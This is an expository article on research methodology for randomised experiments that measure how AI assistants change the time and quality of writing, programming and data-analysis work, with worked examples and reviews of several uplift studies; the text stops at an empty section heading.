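# Designing controlled experiments that compare knowledge work done with and without AI

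## What a comparison of assisted and unassisted work measures

Knowledge work produces information, such as a memo, a program or a sales analysis. Many people now do part of it with AI assistants built on large language models, which write text and code in response to instructions. To find out how much difference the assistants make, researchers run controlled experiments. They give people writing, programming or data analysis tasks, randomly choose who may use AI (or on which tasks), and compare how long the work takes and how good it is. In AI policy, these experiments are often called human uplift studies.

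Participants may use AI in the assisted condition of the experiment but not in the unassisted condition. The deliverable is whatever the participant must hand in. The AI effect is the difference in time or quality that allowing AI causes, for stated people, tasks and tools. Most of the difficulty in measuring it is showing that allowing AI caused the difference.

### Comparisons without random assignment

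The easiest way to look for an AI effect is to compare output before and after a company adopts AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually good records for this, covering 802 developers at one mid-sized software company over 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it.) Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number merged per active developer each month rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

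He and colleagues attribute only part of that to AI. Their main estimate of its share is a rise of 1.46 times. Other changes over the same months affected every developer, whether or not they used AI, including pressure from a public target and the arrival of automated code review. To separate the effect of AI from these changes, the researchers compared each developer with that developer's own earlier months and with colleagues whose AI use did not change at the time. This method assumes that without AI the adopters' output would have moved in parallel with their colleagues', which nobody can fully check. The estimate also depends on the model. When AI use is treated as a single jump on adoption, the estimated increase in pull requests is about 42% in the simplest model, 22% in a model that controls for each calendar month, and 14% and 18% in two methods that compare adopters only with developers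 who had not yet adopted. Neither of the last two estimates is clearly different from zero.

Comparing people who chose AI with people who did not is worse. At this company, the early adopters already produced far more pull requests than the other developers before they started using AI, by nearly two standard deviations (a measure of how widely people spread around the average). Anyone who compared the two groups directly would mistake that head start for an effect of AI. Comparing heavy users with light users has the same problem. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output over nine months while light users gained nothing, but very productive people may use the tool more because they have more work to do with it.

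### Two outcomes, only one of them seen

Statisticians handle this with an idea that Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended beyond randomised experiments. Each person has two potential outcomes on a task, one with AI and one without. The difference between them is the AI effect for that person. Here are four invented analysts, each with a memo to write.

| Analyst | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
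|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 60 |
| Ben | 70 | 50 |
| Chloe | 50 | 30 |
| Dev | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 60 | 40 |

AI saves these people 20 minutes on average, but no researcher ever sees the whole table. Ana writes the memo once, with AI or without it, so researchers learn only one of the two times in Ana's row. They can't find the other by having Ana write the memo again, because by then Ana knows what goes in it.

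Suppose the analysts choose for themselves whether to use AI, and the two fast ones, Chloe and Dev, choose it because they like new tools. The researcher sees an average of 25 minutes with AI and 80 without, and concludes that AI saves 55 minutes. Now suppose that Ana and Ben use AI instead, because they are struggling. The averages from the same table are then 55 minutes with AI and 40 without, and AI seems to slow people down by 15 minutes.

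If a researcher randomly picks the two people who get AI, there are six possible pairs. Depending on the pair, the measured difference is +15, −5, −20, −20, −35 or −55 minutes, and the average of these is −20, the true effect. A single small experiment can still be wrong, but random assignment removes the bias towards one kind of person, and the remaining error from chance shrinks as the number of participants grows. The bias from self-selection does not shrink, so letting ten thousand volunteers choose whether to use AI will give a more precise estimate of the same wrong answer.

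For this to work, one person's result must not depend on what another person received, and "AI" must mean the same thing for everyone who gets it. The first condition fails if Ana passes an AI-written template to Ben, and the second fails if a developer updates its model halfway through the study. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners have both concerns about current systems.

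Asking people how much AI helped them isn't enough, because they have to guess the missing number. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI. The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks with AI took 19% longer. The size of the effect is out of date by now, since the tools were those of early 2025, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to distrust self-reports generally. METR, the research organisation behind the trial, still collects them. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, though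 METR gave reasons to doubt figures that large.

A language model can make the estimate instead. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a model to read records of 5,305 sessions in which seven staff members worked with a coding assistant, and to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without it. Compared with 34 human estimates, the model's were usually within a factor of two or three, and mostly too long. That may be accurate enough to tell a small effect from an enormous one, but it is still an estimate of the unassisted outcome, which a randomised experiment observes in other people or on other tasks.

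### Change in time and change in speed

Most experiments on time report some version of the quantity that Becker and colleagues define:

change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The four analysts average 40 minutes per memo with AI and 60 without. With AI, they take about 33% less time (40 ÷ 60 − 1 ≈ −0.33) and work 50% faster, writing 1.5 times as many memos per hour (60 ÷ 40 = 1.5). Both figures describe the same two averages, but a reader who takes "50% faster" to mean half the time will expect 30-minute memos. The ratio of speeds equals one divided by one plus the change in time, or 1 ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 1.5.

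Studies report either figure, and "speedup" can mean either one. Becker and colleagues use it for a fall in time, and note in a footnote that the word properly refers to a rate. METR (2026), in a February update on a later trial, gives a "speedup" of −18% for programmers returning from the first trial and −4% for new recruits. Both are changes in time, so the minus sign means that the work took less time with AI. The transcript analysis uses the other ratio, time without AI divided by time with it, and found values from about 1.5 to 13. The table gives all these results on both scales.

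| Result | Change in time | Speed with AI, as a multiple of speed without |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, trial of early 2025 | +19% | 0.84 |
| METR, later trial, returning programmers | −18% | 1.22 |
| METR, later trial, new recruits | −4% | 1.04 |
| METR, transcripts of seven staff members | −33% to −92% | 1.5 to 13 |

Both results from the later trial have confidence intervals (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) that include zero. METR also thinks the results understate the benefit of AI, because some programmers would no longer take part if it meant working without it. The choice of scale can also mislead, since large effects that look far apart when measured as speed can look alike when measured as change in time. For example, going from 10 times the speed to 13 times moves the change in time only from −90% to −92%.

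The 13 does not mean that output rose thirteenfold, because people choose which tasks to give to AI, and that choice biases a comparison just as self-selection among people does. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings at the usual speed. The day's output is only 2.5 times as high. Some of the work would also not have been done without AI, including three and a half of the eight AI-assisted pieces that one staff member reviewed. In the survey, the median speed was three times as high, but the median gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. An experiment avoids much of this by choosing the tasks before randomly assigning them, but its result then holds only for those tasks.

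### Being allowed AI, using it, and the AI alone

"Does AI help?" can mean at least three things, and one experiment may answer them differently.

A manager deciding whether to buy AI licences wants to know the effect of letting people use AI, including those who will ignore it. To measure this effect of assignment, which statisticians also call the intention-to-treat effect, researchers compare everyone who was allowed AI with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. Becker and colleagues measured this effect, since their programmers could choose not to use AI on any task where they expected it to be no use.

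An experiment that randomly assigns access to an AI tool measures the effect of access, which can differ greatly from the effect of use that matters to a worker deciding whether to build AI into a daily routine. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms and randomly gave about half of them an AI tool inside their email, document and meeting software. Those with the tool spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, but the average worker with a licence used it in 41% of the weeks, and one in ten never did. For people who became regular users because they received a licence, using the tool in at least half the weeks, the paper estimates a saving of 3.6 hours a week, or 31%.

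Comparing regular users with everyone else would have brought self-selection back in, so they got the 3.6-hour figure essentially by dividing the effect of assignment by the extra share of people who became regular users because they had a licence. The two published figures imply that this share was roughly 36% (1.3 ÷ 3.6). This method assumes that a licence did not change the email time of people who used it less often, say in a third of the weeks. If those people also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high.

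The third question is how well the AI does with no person involved, which a comparison of assisted and unassisted work cannot answer. If graders give memos an average of 60 points when people work alone, 72 when people use AI, and 80 when the AI works alone, AI assistance adds 12 points, but people with AI still score 8 points below the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for papers and extract data, and pooled 1,955 comparisons of assisted and unassisted work from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons also covered the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better, the person or the AI. This probably exaggerates the shortfall somewhat, because chance can inflate the higher of two measured averages, and the few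 experiments that tested AI alone may differ from the rest. Still, most published experiments don't test the AI alone, and doing so could change the practical advice.

An AI working alone does not always do better than a human. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) shows how to compare a human alone, a human with AI and an AI alone using an experiment that randomises only whether the human sees the AI's recommendation. In an application to judges' decisions, replacing the judge with a risk score or a language model made the decisions worse. In a writing or analysis experiment, adding an AI-only comparison takes little extra work. The researcher gives the AI the same instructions and source material as the participants and mixes its output with theirs before grading.

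### Four kinds of validity

Validity is how well the evidence supports a conclusion. It is usually divided into four parts, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adopts this division from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. An experiment can do well on three parts and fail on the fourth.

Internal validity is about whether access to AI caused the difference between the two conditions. Suppose the weaker analysts drop out of the unassisted condition in a data analysis experiment. The faster analysts remain, so the two groups are no longer similar and AI looks less useful than it is.

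Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A researcher who wants to know whether AI improves writing, but scores each memo by counting grammatical errors, will almost certainly find an improvement, even though the memos' arguments may be no better.

External validity is whether the result carries over to other people, tasks, settings and tools. Results from short programming puzzles with a known answer are weak evidence about a week's work on a large, old code base. Becker and colleagues' programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them down, but it might have sped up newcomers to the same code.

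Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the statistical evidence supports the claim. A team might score data analyses on twelve qualities and test each for a difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive each time. If AI changes nothing and the scores are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" finding is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Reporting only that finding would present a chance difference as an effect of AI.

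### The decisions a designer takes

Someone planning such an experiment has to settle these points, ideally before the first participant starts work:

1. Which tasks stand in for the work in question, and whether participants bring their own or the researcher writes them.
2. Whether chance assigns people, single tasks or task sets (groups of tasks that go to one condition as a whole), and how to make the sets equally hard. If everyone works in both conditions, the design also needs counterbalancing, which means swapping between groups which set people do with AI and in which order. Otherwise it is open to carryover, an effect of the first condition that lasts into the second, such as a method learned from the AI.
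3. What the deliverable must contain, how long it may be and which sources people may draw on.
4. Who scores the work and against what standard. Blind grading keeps graders from knowing whether the author could use AI, and grader agreement expresses how far independent graders give the same work the same score.
5. When the clock starts and stops, whether waiting for the AI counts, and how to treat work that is faster but worse.
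6. How to measure skill beforehand, for instance with a baseline task that everyone does without AI before assignment.
7. Which tools each condition permits, whether to add the AI alone as a further comparison, and how to notice people who break the rules.
8. What to do about participants who leave and tasks that nobody finishes.
9. How many people and tasks the experiment needs, and which single result will count as its answer.

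## Choosing tasks in writing, programming and data analysis

A task consists of a brief, the materials that go with it and a statement of what to hand in. People in the unassisted condition must be able to do it in the time available, and some must do it better or faster than others. If nearly everyone fails (a floor effect) or nearly everyone gets full marks (a ceiling effect), the scores cannot show an effect of AI. Researchers check for both by trying the task out on a few people first. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, piloted three versions of its task to make sure that less educated people would find it hard but could still finish it without AI. In the unassisted condition, less educated participants rated the task as harder than better educated participants did, but very few called it very difficult.

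For *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), researchers wrote an easy and a difficult version of 12 kinds of small task, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five. People took longer over the difficult version for 11 of the 12 kinds, and reported more mental effort for all 12. But the researchers pooled work done with and without AI, so these results do not show how hard the tasks were for people working without AI.

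### What a usable task looks like

In writing experiments, the task is usually a short memo that participants can write entirely from material the researcher supplies. They might get two pages of figures and customer complaints from a delivery company, and write 400 words to its operations manager on which of two depots to expand. Everyone starts from the same facts, so skill at searching the web doesn't affect how long they take. But the task leaves out much of what makes memos hard to write at work, such as knowing what the manager already believes.

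A programming task can start from nothing or from existing code. In the first kind, participants write a small program to a specification, and the researcher checks it with automatic tests. In the second, the researcher freezes a project at one version, describes a fault or missing feature, and keeps a set of tests that fail before the change and pass after it. Participants then spend much of their time reading other people's code, as most programmers do most days, and their results will depend on how well they already know the project.

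For data analysis, the researcher can plant a known answer in the dataset. Suppose one sales region seems to be growing fastest only because 200 of its orders appear twice. Participants who remove the duplicates will name a different region, and marking takes seconds. But a right-or-wrong mark is crude, since a careful analysis with one slip scores the same as a blank page. An open question, such as why sales fell in the spring, lets participants show more judgement, but it requires expert graders, and two good answers may disagree.

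### Where the tasks come from

Researchers who write their own tasks control the content and can give every participant the same ones. But they tend to write tasks that are quick to explain and easy to mark, which are often the tasks AI does best. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this problem among the threats to validity, describing it as outcomes that cover only the part of performance that the model makes easier. It also recommends that researchers disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing, partly because such support can influence which tasks they select.

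Researchers can leave some of the choice of tasks to an occupational list. The best known is O*NET, a database sponsored by the US government that lists the typical tasks of each occupation. Researchers who draw tasks from the list at random can't be accused of picking the ones that suit AI. But the entries are general, such as "prepare reports of findings", so researchers still have to invent the company, the data and the reader. Work that doesn't fit into a session, such as a month of negotiation, is left out even if it's on the list.

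Hiring tests are a good compromise because employers have already made them self-contained and gradable, and believe they predict job performance. However, a widely used test may have leaked, and a model may have seen the solutions.

The fourth source is participants' own work, as in Becker and colleagues' trial of early 2025, where programmers brought tasks from projects they knew well. These tasks are the most realistic, but no two are alike, so the researcher needs many of them, and comparing quality across them is hard. Participants can also hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI. This leaves the tasks where AI matters least, so the measured effect is too small.

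### Consulting tasks where GPT-4 helped and hurt

The clearest evidence that the choice of tasks can decide the result comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with Boston Consulting Group, and 758 of its consultants each took part in one of two separate experiments. Everyone first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with OpenAI's model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and short videos and documents on how to use it.

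In the first experiment, 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch through 18 small tasks, which included proposing ten ideas, segmenting the market, and writing a press release and a memo to staff. The other 373 consultants worked on a strategy case. They had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with people inside the company. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interviews.

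| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch: quality, 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe launch: share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe launch: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: how coherent the argument was, 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

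On the shoe launch, AI improved everything the researchers measured. On the brand case, people with AI worked faster but were wrong more often, by 19 percentage points on average across the two AI groups. (The abstract says "19% less likely" to be correct, but relative to the unassisted group's 84.5% the fall is about 23%.) Graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI users' arguments as more coherent, even when the recommendation was wrong. An experiment with only the shoe launch would have found a large benefit, while one with only the brand case, marked for correctness, would have found harm.

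The researchers designed the two sets of tasks to be about equally complex for people, and most consultants solved the brand case without AI. They use the term "jagged frontier" for the pattern in which a model can do one task but not another that looks equally hard to a person. Designers therefore can't judge how hard a task is for AI by piloting it with people.

The researchers deliberately chose tasks on either side of what GPT-4 could do well. They tested the tasks on the model beforehand, over several rounds, until simple instructions produced good work on the shoe launch, and they built the brand case so that the model would go wrong without guidance. So they found a task of the second kind largely because they looked for one. Random assignment showed that consultants often followed the model when it was wrong. It could not show how much of a consultant's work resembles the brand case,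 and with only one task of that kind, the researchers don't offer an estimate. Estimating the average effect of AI on consulting requires sampling tasks from consulting work.

The study's preregistration included neither the idea of a frontier nor a detailed description of the tasks. When results depend so heavily on the tasks, it would be better to register the tasks themselves and keep them sealed until the last participant has finished.

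The journal published the paper in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026), but the experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model can move any given task inside the frontier. A current model may well spot the clue in the interview notes, and the same case might then show a gain from using AI.

### The web server of 2022

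*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early estimate of AI's effect on programming productivity. In May and June 2022, the researchers recruited 95 freelance programmers and randomly gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested lines and whole functions as the programmer typed. Everyone had to write a basic web server in JavaScript that read a request for a file, given as text, and returned either the file or the correct error code. It did not have to handle real network traffic. Participants started from skeleton code with twelve tests that they could see but not change, and the clock stopped when their program first passed all twelve. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, and faster participants earned more.

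Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without took 161, a 56% reduction in time (confidence interval 21% to 89%). The measurement is quite clean for this task because tests determine whether the work is done and the time stamps are automatic.

The task may not represent most programming work. In a comment on Kokotajlo's *Linkpost* (2022), which reported the experiment on LessWrong, Erich Grunewald guessed that the figure was an upper bound. Writing a web server is a common, clearly defined exercise with many examples online, in a language for which Copilot had plenty of training data. It also starts from scratch, while most programmers mostly modify and repair existing code. Another commenter, Julian Bradshaw, disputed the last point, arguing that Copilot could use the surrounding code to guess what came next. Something very close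 to the solution was almost certainly in the training data, though nobody has shown that the solution itself was. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. That is not evidence that the choice of task was biased, but the guidelines on disclosure are meant for such situations.

Peng and colleagues said that they had used a standardised task to get a precise measurement, that benefits might differ elsewhere, and that they had not examined code quality. Later readers mostly dropped these qualifications. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, a small experiment by the consulting firm McKinsey found similar savings, but every study that extended the work to a broader population found smaller ones, and the largest peer-reviewed field experiment found roughly half as much. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports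 that programmers in a company's randomised trial were about 21% faster with AI, while Becker and colleagues' programmers were slower with it. These studies differ in people and tools as well as tasks, so Peng and colleagues' choice of a web server as the task can't explain the whole gap.

The guidelines propose naming the people, the task, the kind of access and the comparison in the same sentence as the effect, which would have prevented much of the confusion. For this experiment, the wording would be roughly: "Among freelance JavaScript programmers writing a toy web server, access to the 2022 version of Copilot cut the time taken by 56% compared with working without it, and any wider claim needs more evidence."

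### Several tasks in one trial

Using several tasks makes a result depend less on any one of them. Lippens and Van der Linden (2026), in *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*, registered such a trial in June. They planned for 307 adults who were about to start work or had recently started, with 138 allowed to use OpenAI's o4-mini model inside an online survey and 169 not allowed any AI. Everyone does four short tasks, one each for writing, information synthesis, creativity and data interpretation. The creativity task always comes first because an unannounced test at the end checks how many of their own ideas people remember. The other three tasks come in random order.

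For each task, the researchers put quality and time on a common scale and average them. The trial's single main result is the mean over the four tasks. They registered that choice before seeing any data, so they can't pick the most flattering task afterwards. But the average could hide a result like the one at Boston Consulting Group. If AI helps with writing and hurts data interpretation, the two effects may cancel, and only the secondary results for each task would show it. With one task per kind of work, even those results can't show whether AI is worse at data interpretation in general or only at this chart. The trial was due to end on 21 September 2026, and the researchers have published no results yet.

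### When the model can do the whole task

A newer problem with short, self-contained tasks is that current models can finish many of them alone. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, which are far larger than a half-hour memo, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out in October 2025 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 some months later. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

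Suppose a memo takes 30 minutes without AI. With AI, a participant who pastes the brief into the model, skims the answer and submits it takes 3 minutes, and one who writes the memo personally with some help takes 24. If 60% of the assisted group delegate the task, the group averages 11.4 minutes, 62% less than without AI. If 80% do, it averages 7.2 minutes, or 76% less. The difference comes only from people's willingness to delegate, since the model and the memo are the same in both cases. The quality score also depends on how many people delegate, because most of the group are submitting the model's work.

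That result is relevant to a manager with a pile of such memos, but we can learn little from it about a week's work that includes deciding what the memo should be about.

The obvious remedy is to make the task longer. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, every participant had eight hours to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on new data). The score is the script's running time, so people can keep improving it instead of finishing early. METR randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, or 1.8 times the speed. Both groups had AI, so this is the advantage of a newer model over an older one, and measuring the effect of AI itself would require a third group without it. The design does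 let METR avoid recruiting people to work without AI, which many now refuse to do.

Long tasks are expensive. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that METR cut its pay for programmers from $150 to $50 an hour between trials, and they believe this affected who took part. Even at $50, paying sixty people for eight hours each costs $24,000, compared with $1,500 for half an hour each. The money usually pays for only one task, so the results depend on a single task, as they did with the web server.

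Long tasks also stay difficult for AI only for a while. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original measurements. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, and an experiment can take about that long from first pilot to last participant. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A two-hour task that depends on judgement may therefore remain a useful test for longer than a two-day task that a computer can check.

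Tasks can also depend on private context, which the participant knows and the model doesn't, such as why a client rejected last year's plan. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met its standard for an employee. Missing context may not have been the cause, but the result suggests that an organisation's own work is a good place to look for tasks. Putting the context in a file does little to keep it from the model, because participants can upload the file. Either participants have to know the context already, as they would on their own projects, or the researcher has to supply it in person, perhaps by playing a client whom they can question.

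The most promising option is a task that neither the person nor the AI can finish alone in the time allowed. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) used a task from a software company's hiring test for data scientists. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that do not record who left. Job applicants had several days to do this without AI, while the study's 20 participants had 30 minutes with an AI agent.

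When the researchers gave the agent only the brief, it made up the missing column from other columns and then predicted it from those same columns. For instance, it might mark everyone with few meetings as a leaver and then find that few meetings predict leaving. The reported accuracy of about 90% was therefore meaningless. Eleven of the 20 participants handed in work with this flaw. Participants completed anywhere from none to all of the task, with a median of half, so there was no floor or ceiling effect. All 20 had access to AI, so the study does not measure the effect of AI, but its task would suit an experiment that does. A newer model may avoid the mistake that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made.

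Whichever option designers choose, they can test it with little effort by giving the model exactly what participants will get, perhaps ten times, and having graders mark the results alongside a few that people produced without AI. If the model passes nearly every time, the experiment will mostly measure delegation. If it fails where people succeed, as with the brand case, the result will depend on whether participants notice the model's mistakes. Designers should repeat the test just before the first participant starts, using the exact version of the model that participants will use.

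## Matching task sets and assigning them to the two conditions

People differ in how fast they work, and tasks differ in how long they take. An experiment has to keep both differences from being mistaken for an effect of AI, and how well it does so depends mostly on what the researcher randomizes. Four designs are common. Researchers can put different people in each condition, either straight away or after everyone completes a baseline task without AI. They can use a crossover, in which everyone works both with and without AI, on a different task set each time. Or they can randomly assign each task to a condition.

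Researchers often analyse the natural logarithm of the time because a few people or tasks always take very long. On that scale, doubling the time always adds 0.69, whether it goes from 10 minutes to 20 or from one hour to two. Raising e to the difference between conditions and subtracting one gives the proportional change in time, so a difference of −0.36 means about 30% less time.

### Separate groups

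The simplest design needs only one task set. A researcher might shuffle a list of 60 people by computer, allow the first 30 to use AI, ask the other 30 to work without it, and compare the two averages. Peng and colleagues used this design in their web server experiment. Both groups do the same tasks, so a hard task slows them equally, and each person works in only one condition, so nothing can carry over from one to the other.

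What remains is the difference between people. Suppose log time on the task has a standard deviation of 0.6, so that someone one standard deviation slower than the typical person takes 1.8 times as long. The standard error of the estimate, which says how far chance typically moves it from the truth, is then

0.6 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 0.155

If AI saves 30% of the time and the experiment estimates exactly that, the 95% confidence interval still runs from a 5% saving to a 48% saving.

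Researchers can improve on simple random assignment by grouping people into bands by years of experience and randomly assigning them within each band, which prevents most of the experienced people from ending up in the same condition. This helps only to the extent that experience predicts speed on the task.

### A baseline task before random assignment

How fast someone has just written one memo is a better predictor of how fast they will write another. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) describes an experiment based on this. The experiment ran from 27 January to 21 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the paper became a standard reference on AI and professional writing.

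Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. The participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resource professionals and managers. Each did two writing tasks from their own occupation, such as a press release, a short report, an analysis plan or a delicate email, and each task was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 depending on the quality of their work. Experienced people from the same occupations rated quality on a scale of 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

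Everyone did the first task before the researchers mentioned ChatGPT. Then a random half registered for it, received guidance, and learned that they could use it on the second task if they found it useful. The other half registered for Overleaf, an online document editor unrelated to the task, so that the hassle of opening an account wouldn't affect the mood or stamina of only one group.

| | Without ChatGPT | ChatGPT allowed on second task |
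|---|---|---|
| First task, minutes | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| First task, grade | 3.63 | 3.77 |
| Second task, minutes | 27 | 17 |
| Second task, grade | 3.80 | 4.53 |

The first two rows show that the groups started out nearly equal. They differed at the 10% significance level on two of the 13 characteristics the researchers compared. More of the ChatGPT group had jobs (96% against 91%), and more worked in human resources (11% against 6%). Chance alone would produce one or two such differences in 13 comparisons, so these two don't suggest that the random assignment went wrong.

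The second-task averages imply 37% less time, the same figure as in Noy and Zhang's working paper of March 2023, which had 444 participants. The published article compares each person's second task with their first and puts the saving at 11 minutes, or 40%. Both figures estimate the effect of being assigned to the ChatGPT group. They understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because 80% of that group used it and an estimated 10 to 20% of the other group did too.

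In this design nobody works without AI after having had it, so a method learned from the AI cannot carry over into the unassisted work. Practice and tiredness may change how well people do on a second task, but they affect both groups. The drawback is that half the hours the researcher pays for go to work that everyone does the same way.

How much the baseline task improves precision depends on how the researcher uses it. Let r be the correlation between a person's results on the two tasks. Subtracting the first result from the second and comparing the changes multiplies the standard error by √(2 × (1 − r)). Using the first result to predict the second in a regression multiplies it by √(1 − r²). When r = 0.5, subtraction leaves the standard error unchanged, while regression lowers it from 0.155 to 0.134. When r is below 0.5, subtraction increases the standard error because it adds more noise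 from the first task than it removes. The correlation for grades in Noy and Zhang's unassisted group was 0.41, and they analysed changes, so their baseline task probably did little to improve precision on quality. It was useful in other ways, such as showing whether weaker writers gained more.

### Why swapping the sets works

In a crossover experiment, each person does one task set with AI and a different one without it, so the researcher has to avoid mistaking a difference between the sets for an effect of AI.

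Suppose set A takes 60 minutes without AI and set B takes 40, and AI cuts the time on both by a third, to 40 and 27 minutes. If everyone does set A with AI and set B without, both take 40 minutes and AI appears to save no time. If everyone does the reverse, they take 27 minutes with AI and 60 without, and AI appears to cut the time by 56%.

Counterbalancing uses both arrangements. Here, t is the AI effect and d is how much longer set A takes than set B, both in log time.

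| | Set A | Set B | Log time with AI minus log time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | with AI | without AI | t + d |
| Group 2 | without AI | with AI | t − d |
| Average of the two groups | | | t |

The difference in difficulty between the task sets is added in one group's result and subtracted in the other's, so it cancels when the two are averaged. You don't need to know its size. In the example, group 1 gives 0 and group 2 gives −0.81. The average is −0.405, and e^−0.405 is 0.67, the correct answer of a third less time.

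The researcher has to average the two groups' results with equal weight. If group 1 has 40 people and group 2 has 20, averaging over all 60 people leaves a third of d in the estimate, and the saving looks like 24% instead of 33%. A regression that includes a term for the task set avoids this error.

People may also speed up with practice or slow down from tiredness, so the order has to swap too. This takes four groups, here with 15 people each:

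| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | set A with AI | set B without |
| 1b | set B without | set A with AI |
| 2a | set B with AI | set A without |
| 2b | set A without | set B with AI |

Practice now helps the assisted work in two groups and the unassisted work in the other two, so its effect cancels out for the same reason that the effect of difficulty does.

### What does not cancel

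Swapping does not remove carryover, because carryover runs mostly in one direction. Suppose the people who have AI first learn a better way to structure a report, and their later unassisted work takes 10% less time as a result. The people who start without AI learn nothing comparable. In log time, this shortens unassisted work by 0.105 for half the participants, or 0.053 on average, so a true saving of 33% looks like 29%. Carryover can also make AI look better than it is, because someone who has just had an assistant may find the unassisted session tedious and work more slowly.

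Drug trials deal with carryover by leaving a gap between treatments until the first drug has left the body, but a gap does little about what people have learned. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, one short session with ChatGPT changed how people worked for weeks. Two weeks after the session, 34% of participants who had received ChatGPT had used it in their jobs in the past week, against 18% of the others. After two months the figures were 42% and 27%.

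If carryover is a concern, the researcher can discard the second session and compare the first sessions alone, as separate groups. Carryover can't affect that comparison, but its standard error is twice as large. It's better to decide beforehand whether to use the second session than to test for carryover and use it only if the test finds none. That test compares separate groups of people, so it misses most carryover of a realistic size. The decision can instead be based on whether the AI could teach participants anything that they would use an hour later. It probably couldn't if the task is routine extraction of facts from documents, but it almost certainly could if the task is learning a new programming library.

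The AI effect may also differ between the sets. If AI halves the time on set A and adds 10% to the time on set B, the crossover gives an average saving of 26%, which describes neither set. Comparing each person's times on the two sets can't reveal the problem, because a harder set and a set on which AI helps less can produce the same result. Group 1 gives the effect on A plus d, the difference in difficulty between the sets, and group 2 gives the effect on B minus d, so there are two measurements for three unknowns. To separate them, the researcher has to compare the two groups' times on set A, and this comparison between different people has a larger error.

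### What each person's second session buys

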